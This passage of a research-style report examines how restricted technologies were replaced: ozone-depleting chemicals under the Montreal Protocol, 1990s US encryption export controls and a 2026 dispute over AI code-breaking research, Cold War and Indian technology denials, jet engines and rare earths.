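Electronics manufacturers offer the clearest example of a changed process. They used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering, because the flux that helps solder bond can leave a corrosive residue. In January 1988, four months after the Protocol was signed, AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method that it said worked as well as CFC-113.

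AT&T, the Canadian company Nortel and the EPA then organized an industry group to speed up the search for alternatives. Its members developed "no-clean" soldering, which makes it unnecessary to wash the boards. Andersen and colleagues trace part of the idea to Brazilian engineers at Ford's São Paulo operation, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants. Manufacturers needed circuit boards that would not corrode, and no-clean soldering let them make these without the solvent they had thought essential.

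Large buyers spread the new methods. An American law required labels on products made with ozone-depleting substances, which was nearly impossible to apply to equipment with thousands of parts of unknown origin. The EPA quietly agreed not to enforce the rule for electronics if the companies cleaned up their shared supply chains. The companies told suppliers that they would buy only certified parts, and offered to finance the changeover and pay higher prices if necessary. In Thailand, the group found that multinational companies, including its own members, used 80 or 90 percent of these solvents to make exports. The companies pledged to stop using the solvents there within a year of stopping at home.

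Some of the dependence came only from purchasing rules. Military specifications had required ozone-depleting substances, and armed forces removed those requirements on a large scale. Experts also found that water sprinklers could safely replace halon for protecting most electronic equipment. The greater danger was losing data or interrupting business, which companies could guard against by keeping backup data and computers at another site.

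### What made the change faster

The first limits were modest, but governments could tighten them without starting again. According to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, adding a new substance takes an amendment, which governments have to ratify. Speeding up the schedule for a listed substance takes only an "adjustment", which enters into force automatically. By 2016 the parties had agreed on five amendments and six rounds of adjustments. A company that invested in alternatives could therefore expect demand to grow.

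Some companies moved before the rules required it. Carmakers' joint promise to adopt HFC-134a persuaded chemical producers to invest early, and the European Union phased out CFCs and halons about a year ahead of schedule. These early moves make it hard to separate the effect of the timetable from that of consumer pressure or corporate commitments. But companies probably found it easier to make voluntary promises once their competitors faced the same deadline.

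The parties restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, which gave countries a reason to join because they could not stay out and still sell freely to members. Almost all the major producers had signed at the start, and by 2009 ratification was universal. The parties still use trade as a penalty. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of weaker ozone-depleting substances. IISD describes this as the first suspension of its kind.

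Richer countries also paid for part of the change. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching, and it has since financed more than $3 billion of activities. Andersen and colleagues criticize it for paying only for compliance. Countries that wanted to move faster had trouble getting money, and some increased their use of the chemicals before their first limits took effect. In May 2026 the expert panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, but several donors objected that this was too high. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the Protocol's administrative office.

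Expert panels helped settle whether alternatives worked. Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, set up the first ones in 1988 and let them publish without political censorship. The technology panel recruited engineers from companies and armed forces that were already trying to stop using the chemicals, and at first it excluded experts from the companies that produced them. This expertise proved useful for halon, a firefighting chemical. Testing and training caused 90 percent of halon emissions, so users could stop most emissions and still use halon on actual fires. Two panel members who also held senior positions in the US Air Force and a fire-standards body organized the research and demonstrations for that change. The parties ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended production of any other ozone-depleting substance.

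The panels also made mistakes. Andersen and colleagues say that the foam committee promoted fluorinated chemicals too strongly and dismissed market evidence for an alternative. The refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons because they are flammable, although engineers can design equipment that uses them safely. These judgments may have led more users than necessary to adopt HFCs.

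### Harmful replacements and illegal production

HFCs do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. So in 2016 the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce them too. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

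The switch away from CFCs still greatly benefited the climate, because CFCs are themselves greenhouse gases. In 2007, Guus Velders and colleagues, including Andersen, estimated that the phaseout would avoid emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010. That was five to six times the reduction target for the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. The main regret about HFCs is that users adopted them even where better alternatives existed.

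Restricting a replacement can also make it harder to phase out the original chemical. Suppliers of firefighting agents now face limits on the HFCs that many users adopted in place of halons. A proposed European restriction on a much wider class of fluorinated chemicals could remove other alternatives. In an earlier decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties warned that slow progress on alternatives could lead some sectors to return to halons.

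Some companies evaded the controls even where substitutes were available. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Researchers later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Foam makers had legal alternatives, so the increase suggests weak enforcement more than a lack of substitutes.

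Scientists found the CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air, which would not work for a controlled item that leaves no trace in the air. Even for gases, the method can leave some emissions unexplained. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel cites research on unexplained emissions in China of methyl bromide, a fumigant that the Protocol also controls, amounting to 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. In November 2026 the parties again discussed improving the monitoring network but could not agree on how to run new stations.

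### The uses that were left

A country that wants to exempt a use from a ban has to argue that no adequate alternative is available, so the exemptions are in effect a public list of uses that are hard to replace. For methyl bromide, the list of "critical uses" is now empty. The last request came in 2025, by which time countries had phased out about 62,000 tonnes over 30 years.

However, the parties fully exempted methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods shortly before shipment from the controls. These uses consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects some quarantine pests to require the chemical for a long time, but finds that several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment are safer and at least as effective. A use can thus stay exempt because methyl bromide is hard to replace, or because nobody has made users replace it. As further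 evidence, IISD reports that New Zealand and China sharply reduced their consumption over the last decade while India and Pakistan increased theirs.

Aircraft pose a more difficult problem. Their engines and cargo compartments still rely on halon 1301, which puts out fires without requiring anyone to reach them. Since the end of production, users have depended on recycled stock. The panel has estimated four times when the supply will run out:

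| Year of estimate | World stock (tonnes) | Available stock (tonnes) | Run-out date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

The available stock shrinks faster than the total because owners of installed systems use it to refill them after a fire, a false alarm or a leak. For the 2026 estimate, the panel divided the world's halon by sector, assumed a rate of loss for each, and adjusted the rates until total losses matched its separate emissions model for 2015 to 2024. It then calculated when the available stock would reach zero. Twenty scenarios gave dates from 2030 to 2042. After discarding those that implied implausible losses, the panel estimated 2035, plus or minus four years. The latest plausible date is now ten years earlier than in the 2022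 estimate, and the earliest is one year later.

Scrapped ships have supplied less than expected. An older study predicted 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over three years. Owners often remove the valuable cylinders for use on other ships, and thieves take some.

Aircraft designs now in production will need halon for at least another 50 years. The leading replacement candidate for cargo compartments is a blend of a newer agent with carbon dioxide, but no aircraft manufacturer had approved it by May 2026. Manufacturers are reluctant to commit to it while Europe may restrict the newer agent. Andersen and colleagues put more blame on the large surplus of halon left after 1994, which gave airlines little reason to look for alternatives. The two explanations are compatible, because a stockpile removes the urgency just when the slow process of certifying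 a replacement should begin.

Governments noted the uncertain halon supply in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/4*, adopted in November 2025, and asked the panel to work with the International Civil Aviation Organization on a better estimate. When the parties discussed the result in July 2026, Canada and Australia expressed concern about the run-out date. The parties closed the item but may take it up again in 2027. In November 2026 they adopted 22 decisions in Kigali, and the main results reported by the Ozone Secretariat concerned the Multilateral Fund, emissions of one especially potent HFC, and the organization of the expert panels. The aviation organization's members have already raised the possibility of an "essential use" exemption for cargo compartments, which could allow new halon production. The panel points out that this would be difficult in practice because the procedure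 relies on each country to state its annual needs, and no country can work out its own share for civil aviation.

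## Did export rules hold back strong encryption?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments were once its main users, but in the 1990s banks, companies and ordinary internet users began to need it too. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, mainly because its spread would leave the National Security Agency (NSA) able to read fewer of the foreign messages it intercepted.

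Export controls on encryption have a mixed record. They look almost certain to fail, because anyone who has an encryption program can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad over a telephone line, whereas a centrifuge or a cylinder of halon has to be manufactured and shipped. Researchers in many countries also know the mathematics behind encryption. But many people never used the strong encryption they could have obtained.

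### Software as a munition

The US government classed most encryption software as a munition, which put it under the same export rules as weapons. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of experts from law, intelligence and computer science, reports that the State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions license and that no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which handled goods with both civilian and military uses, had to decide within 120 days. It also had to consider whether comparable products were available from foreign suppliers, which the State Department was free to ignore.

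In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could move to the easier Commerce rules if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of values an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every value in 15 days. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dated from 1977, used 56-bit keys, and trying all of those at the same speed would have taken about 2,700 years. The committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

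Some of the rules' results were hard to defend. The State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included working encryption code, but restricted a disk containing the same code. Prosecutors also investigated Philip Zimmermann after someone else posted PGP, his free e-mail encryption program, on the internet. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The committee nevertheless saw the government's logic, since 20 million copies of a good program abroad might threaten American intelligence even if two copies would not.

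### What officials wanted

The committee recorded two main purposes for the controls. The first was to delay, rather than prevent, the spread and use of strong encryption around the world, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run. The second was to let the government watch and influence what companies developed, because companies had to show officials any product they wanted to export.

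According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration also wanted companies to adopt "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain when they have legal grounds. No law limited the strength of encryption inside the United States, but most companies did not want to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners. Export rules therefore gave the administration indirect influence over what Americans used. Officials conceded that strong products without key recovery already existed, but said that few people used them and that the government could at least restrain their spread.

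Given these aims, the existence of strong foreign products did not prove that the controls had failed, though critics often argued as if it did. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe called the controls "futile" because strong products were readily available overseas.

### Counting products

The critics' main evidence was a survey that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began in 1993. By December 1997 it had identified 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the total to 805 products from 35 countries by May 1999. The team found most of the new entries by searching the web, but also posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and looked through trade magazines and buyers' guides. At least 167 products used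 algorithms the team counted as strong, meaning alternatives to DES that allowed longer keys. The team judged that foreign and American products were of similar quality on average.

An industry coalition, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the 1999 work, and two of its five authors worked for the security company Network Associates, but the list was published, so anyone could check the count. The increase of 149 products in 17 months is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from better searching, because the team concentrated on finding products missing from the list. For example, Mexico's total rose from one to six when the team discovered a single company that had existed since 1996.

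The quality of the products is also uncertain. When the National Research Council's committee looked at the earlier survey, the survey listed more than 800 products, including American ones. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all of them but copies of fewer than 10 percent. The committee found serious weaknesses in some foreign products just by reading brochures and manuals. One British program accepted a one-character key. But the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average.

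The larger problem is that counting products does not measure use. A program with a hundred customers adds as much to the total as a web browser with millions.

### Who had the customers?

By contrast, a joint market study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, according to *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1996). Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the Senate that July that American companies made the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, and had few viable foreign competitors (*New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, 1996). Most of these programs used keys of 40 bits or less so that companies could export them freely. American companies did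 face competition in specialized security software, especially from Britain, Germany and Israel.

The study drew on reports from 31 US embassies and on NSA tests of 28 foreign products, some of which proved less secure than advertised. Its evidence on the harm to American companies was thin, because only 36 of the about 200 firms that received the Commerce Department's questionnaire replied. The NSA also had as much interest in defending the controls as the software industry had in attacking them.

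Even so, the study said that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security features of their general-purpose software. This is compatible with the product surveys. Foreign companies offered hundreds of alternatives, but most people kept the American software they already had, along with its weak encryption. They had chosen their word processor or browser for other reasons, and a separate encryption program was less convenient.

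German internet banking was an exception. Brokat, a company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than American companies could export in their browsers. A US government advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, reported that by 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue by then, because it had used its position to sell banks other e-commerce software. The committee, whose members came partly from industry, blamed the export rules for giving Brokat its opening. Brokat may have had other advantages in its home market, but the timing and the product fit that explanation well.

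### How the rules ended

The government loosened the controls in stages. The changes below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* and, for 1992, the National Research Council. Embargoed countries were excluded throughout.

| Date | What companies could export more freely |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | Keys of any length with key recovery, or 56-bit keys if the company promised to develop key recovery within two years |
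| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, and stronger products for insurers, medical users and some others |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for most buyers outside government, and retail products for any buyer, after a technical review |
| October 2000 | Most products for any buyer in 23 countries, generally without a 30-day wait |

The government did not say that foreign competition had defeated the controls. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, he ordered that the usual rules on foreign availability not apply to it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) argued that the controls could be very effective because only a small number of countries could make highly sophisticated encryption. The bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) acknowledged that this number was growing but still judged that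 the controls could be very effective, arguing that the growth was mostly among friendly countries and that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

Licensing figures are a poor measure of how restrictive the rules were. In fiscal 1999 the government denied only 20 of 1,749 applications. But companies had told the National Research Council's committee that they did not apply for a license when officials indicated beforehand that it would be denied.

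The courts put some pressure on the government as well. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with a lower court that the licensing rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech, although other courts rejected similar challenges.

### Weak encryption at home

Americans were free to use any encryption, but many used the weaker version made for export. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops and offered a weaker one over the internet, where foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans had the weaker browser because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default, and the committee expected that many American customers would never replace it. The FBI told the committee that the export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products in the United States.

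Some of this weakness outlasted the rules by many years. The State Department's 1992 conditions also limited the keys that two computers used to set up a secure connection, usually to 512 bits. (These keys work differently from the 40-bit kind and must be much longer to give the same protection.) Software makers added "export-grade" modes to comply, and many kept them after the government dropped the restriction in 2000 so that new programs could still communicate with old ones. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, known as FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could intercept a connection make a modern browser and a website use those old modes. By then, computers were fast enough to break 512-bit keys cheaply, which put even Americans using current software at risk.

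### Did the controls fail?

The controls did little to keep strong encryption from the governments whose communications American intelligence most wanted to read. The National Research Council's committee noted that major powers tended to use encryption they had developed themselves, and that some foreign targets already had encryption that was unbreakable in practice. It generally expected rich governments and large corporations to develop their own, and smaller companies and poorer governments to buy what was on the market.

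The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption among those ordinary buyers. It also cautioned that a general lack of interest in security may have mattered as much, since few people used encryption even in the United States. But the export rules had weakened the software that Americans used too, so the comparison with American users is imperfect.

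*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the survey during a debate over whether companies should have to give police a way into encrypted devices. Schneier and his colleagues asked readers of his blog for suggestions, then searched app stores, code repositories and online lists. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44 percent of the foreign products were free. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but neither survey claimed to be complete, and very few of the 1999 products appeared in the new one. Some projects could also move easily between countries. When the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, groups in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it in their own versions.

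Schneier and colleagues conclude from the 1999 survey that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world, but a count of products can't establish that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the restrictions. The controls may even have raised the foreign total by encouraging companies like Brokat. The team argues persuasively that people with something serious to hide can switch from a weakened product to a foreign program, while those who give little thought to surveillance keep the default. This argument applies to the 1990s as well.

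The controls therefore failed to deny strong encryption to anyone determined to have it, but they probably helped to keep default security weak for roughly a decade. About eight years passed between the 40-bit agreement and the rules of January 2000, and people kept using older software after that. If the aim was delay, the controls were a partial success. It is difficult to say whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because the value of the messages that the NSA could read is secret. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought that a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. The weak defaults that helped American intelligence also exposed American companies and citizens to anyone else who wanted to read their data.

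### The dispute over AI and code-breaking

In December 2026 the US government was again trying to slow the spread of knowledge about encryption, this time about how to break it. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

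VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that all three had. The NSA is also considering formal rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* mentions security clearances for sensitive research and limits on how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts oppose such controls, saying they would harm national security.

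The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar case that month in her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favors careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each company's researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption. This supports her argument, since others with similar models could probably do the same.

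A pause might still gain more time than the 1990s rules did, because only a few companies may now have models capable of this work. The 1990s rules covered programs that foreign companies were already selling. The extra time would help if organizations used it to replace vulnerable encryption. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the NSA has published guidance urging companies to adopt those standards.

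## Which restricted technologies proved hard to replace?

Some restricted technologies took decades to replace, and even then several of the replacements were worse than the originals. Unlike an encryption program, a jet engine is hard to copy, even for a country that has the drawings and an engine to take apart.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

Western countries coordinated their embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal arrangement without a treaty. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on lists of goods they would not sell, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

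The Soviet Union obtained much of the restricted technology it wanted, mostly by evading the controls. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were assigned to steal foreign technology, some sixty of them at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The KGB also bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services, which also collected openly available material. Some Western companies sold willingly, and American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Legal sales also grew during the détente of the 1970s, when thousands of exceptions to the rules were granted each year.

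Soviet microelectronics, and the computers that depended on it, still lagged behind the West's. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. On those figures, Soviet industry covered about sixteen years of Western progress in ten, which is surprisingly fast for an industry reputed to be unable to learn. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with one from 1978, when the director of the department's export control effort put the American lead in electronics at only about two to five years and gave the controls part of the credit. The department also had reasons to present the controls as useful and Soviet theft as dangerous.

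Like Broadberry and Harrison, Lind and Mastanduno attribute the lag more to the Soviet economy than to the embargo. Installing a new process put factory managers at risk of missing their quotas. By the time Soviet engineers had fully reproduced a Western plant, Western companies were using newer technology. Imported equipment could also leave its users dependent on the seller. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, nevertheless thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

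The best-known breach of CoCom's rules concerned submarine propellers. Soviet spies had learned how the United States made propellers that were hard to hear, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). The Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state-owned firm then removed this barrier by illegally selling the Soviet Union better machines. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had become much quieter.

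### India's rocket engine and its supercomputer

India met two American denials within a few years of each other, and they turned out very differently.

In 1991 the Indian space agency agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines from the Soviet Union, along with the knowledge of how to make them. These engines burn gases liquefied by cooling, and India wanted them to lift heavier communications satellites. The United States objected that the deal broke international rules on missile technology and imposed sanctions. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines but withheld the production knowledge. India started its own program the next year. Its first engine failed in flight in April 2010, and a second attempt succeeded in January 2014, a little over twenty years after Russia's decision. India kept its rocket program flying with the Russian engines in the meantime, so it retained some capability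 but depended on a foreign supplier for two decades.

The other denial concerned supercomputers, which India wanted to buy from the American company Cray in the 1980s. The US government allowed the sale of a less powerful model for weather forecasting but refused the one Indian scientists wanted for general research. In 1988 the Indian government set up a center to build a supercomputer from many commercially available processors working in parallel. The center presented its first machine, PARAM 8000, in 1991.

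This pathway substitution took India three years instead of twenty. The new machine could not match a Cray on every task, because many processors working together do badly when each step of a problem has to wait for the last. But they do well on problems that split into separate parts, which include much of scientific computing, and India could still buy the processors abroad.

Goswami sorts denial regimes by how much of the supply chain the suppliers control and how well they cooperate. He places the supercomputer controls in a middle category, "Fragile Bloc", because a target could turn to countries outside the arrangement. This explains only part of India's success. Its engineers got round the controls mainly by building a different kind of computer, which they could have done even if every maker of conventional supercomputers had refused to sell. India had no comparable shortcut for the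 rocket engine, so it had to replicate the engine after Russia withdrew.

### Jet engines and knowledge that nobody can write down

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that a country can steal the plans of a modern weapon and still fail to build it, mainly because it lacks *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire through experience and cannot fully put into words. Someone with thirty years in manufacturing may recognize that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Large organizations also divide this knowledge among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what they knew.

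Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's military technology. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany copied it within three to five years, although the German navy had ignored intelligence about the design and was slow to invest in some of the technology. China had far more help with stealth fighters. It stole some fifty terabytes of data that included American designs, obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and learned production methods from Russian engineers. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, but it was still inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service in 2005.

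Engines were the greatest weakness of China's J-20 fighter. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but the more advanced engine intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft flew with Russian engines or older Chinese ones. The Chinese engines in an earlier fighter, copied from a Russian model, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with 400 for the Russian originals.

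A country can also lose tacit knowledge. The United States made a material for nuclear warheads in the 1980s, but when it later needed more, few records remained and most of the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

The battleship and the fighter are only two cases, a century apart, and they differ in many ways besides complexity. Gilli and Gilli also set a demanding standard, since an aircraft that falls short of the F-22 may still be good enough for much of what China wants. They slightly underestimate how much China saved by copying. They put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply 16 to 30 percent.

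China has since come closer. According to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*, J-20s began entering service in 2026 with the WS-15, the Chinese engine designed for them. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* bases a similar conclusion on a photograph of an aircraft still in factory primer. The EurAsian Times reports that China's state broadcaster credits the WS-15 with about as much thrust as the F-35's engine. But thrust is easier to demonstrate than durability, and it is still unknown whether the engine will run for hundreds of hours between overhauls.

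The right engine therefore arrived about nine years after the aircraft. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument fairly well, because they predicted that copying would be slow and expensive, and said explicitly that they were not predicting China would fail.

Progress on airliners has been slower. An airline would not buy an engine that needs frequent attention, though a fighter can enter service with one. China's C919 passenger jet first flew in 2017 and still uses engines made by a joint venture of the American company GE Aerospace and France's Safran. In 2025, during a trade dispute, Washington temporarily stopped exports of these engines. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the Chinese replacement may get its safety certificate in 2027 or 2028. The C919 will then need flight tests and a further certification with the new engine.

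Jet engines also depend on specialized suppliers. In Aviation Week's *China May Have Flown J-20 With Domestic WS-15 Engines*, a program lead at a Beijing materials institute said the WS-15 was in serial production but acknowledged weaknesses in China's supply of superalloys, metals that stay strong at very high temperatures.

### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used to make the strong magnets in electric motors and weapons. China has restricted their export more than once, with very different results.

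In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China cut off rare earth supplies to Japan. Gholz and Hughes (2021) studied the episode in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* because it looked like a best case for economic pressure, but found that market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that China's restrictions that year also prompted foreign industries that used rare earths to innovate. It argues that this response may have been strong enough to leave those industries better off.

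Part of what looked like substitution in 2010, however, was smuggling. The NZ Herald reports that Chinese gangs, working with local officials, had been smuggling up to half of China's annual rare earth production abroad, which undermined the embargo. Weeks after the embargo ended, Beijing tried to close this route by sending forces to storm the valley in Jiangxi province that produced much of the world's supply of the heavier rare earths.

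In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven of the heavier rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere had to cut production or close plants for a time. The Irish Examiner's *Car makers 'in full panic' over rare-earths shortage amid China's export controls* explained that even an ordinary car has dozens of parts with such magnets, including the motors for side mirrors and windshield wipers. Markets did not adjust fast enough in 2025 to prevent the plant closures, although the advocacy site Human Progress had cited the 2010 rare earth dispute as proof that flexible markets can neutralize this kind of pressure.

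The main change between 2010 and 2025 was in who made the magnets. The IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share of world magnet production at almost 95 percent, up from about 50 percent two decades ago. In 2010, a foreign magnet maker could keep producing if it found rare earth metal, but by 2025 few foreign magnet makers were left. China also chose its targets well, restricting dysprosium and terbium. Magnets that must withstand high temperatures need one or the other, and ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* notes that the American mine at Mountain Pass cannot produce a meaningful amount of either.

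The worst phase of the 2025 shortage lasted about two months and ended when Beijing granted licenses, so it was too short to show how well buyers could find substitutes in a longer one. Magnets made outside China continued to cost significantly more, which gives companies a reason to build alternatives. Reuters' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA* reports that new refineries in the United States and Malaysia helped lower China's share of refining from 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and that planned projects could lower it to 70 percent by 2035. Magnets remain the weak point, because planned production would amount to only a third of expected mine output by 2035, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

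China has kept its April 2025 licensing rules in force. In October 2025 it announced broader controls, which it has since suspended until January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

### What made these technologies hard to replace?

The technologies that proved hard to replace tend to share four features: tacit knowledge, many suppliers that depend on one another, tight performance requirements, and a state of the art that keeps advancing. No case has all four to the same degree, and cases where one is missing help show how much each matters.

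China had more money and more access to secrets for its jet engines than Germany had for its battleships, so tacit knowledge explains the contrast between the two cases better than either of those does. Tacit knowledge is not always the decisive barrier, since Soviet shipyards evidently had enough skill to make propellers with foreign milling machines once the machines arrived. A control on a machine is most secure when the buyer would also struggle to use it, which was closer to the situation at the Soviet chemical plants.

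A technology that depends on many suppliers is harder to replace, because a country that obtains one item still lacks the others. The Soviet Union could acquire chip-making equipment, but its planned economy had few direct links between industries to provide materials and parts. The basic uranium centrifuge did not depend on many suppliers, and a small team could master it. General industrial strength helps only partly. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and still had trouble with superalloys, because few other industries need metal of that quality.

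The evidence is clearest for performance requirements, because the same input can be easy to replace in one use and hard in another. Halon, for example, was easy to replace in computer rooms but hard to replace in aircraft. India's scientists could accept a computer that was slower at some tasks, but they would lose a satellite if the rocket engine were slightly too weak or unreliable.

Rapid progress in a technology has less effect on how long the first copy takes than on whether the copy is still useful when it is finished. Cryogenic engines were an established technology when India was refused them. India still took two decades to develop one, but it ended up with roughly what it had set out to get. Soviet chipmakers kept copying plants that were out of date by the time the copies were finished. Progress elsewhere can also help the restricted party, if that party is free to buy the results.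 Commercial processors improved quickly in the 1990s, and each generation gave India's engineers better parts for their next supercomputer.

Rare earths don't fit this list well. The metals do not change, and American and Japanese companies made magnets from them long before China dominated the business. China's hold depends more on its market share and on the years it takes to open a mine or build a refinery. Know-how may also matter, since the controls that Beijing has suspended also cover equipment and technology for processing rare earths.

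## How often does substitution succeed, and how long does it take?

Nobody can give a general success rate for substitution, because nobody has a list of all the attempts. People remember Iraq's electromagnetic factory and India's rocket engine because something dramatic happened. If a government drops a plan early because of a control, there may be no record to find, so the known cases probably make restricted parties look more successful than they are. Easy successes also go unrecorded, such as when an engineer who is refused one component orders a different one the same afternoon, and their absence biases the known cases in the opposite direction.

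Even careful counts tend to leave out governments that never started a program, as Kemp's count of centrifuge programs and Hymans's count of bomb projects both do. The answer also depends on what "success" means. The United States succeeded with synthetic rubber in under a year if success means a working product, and in about two years if it means large-scale production.

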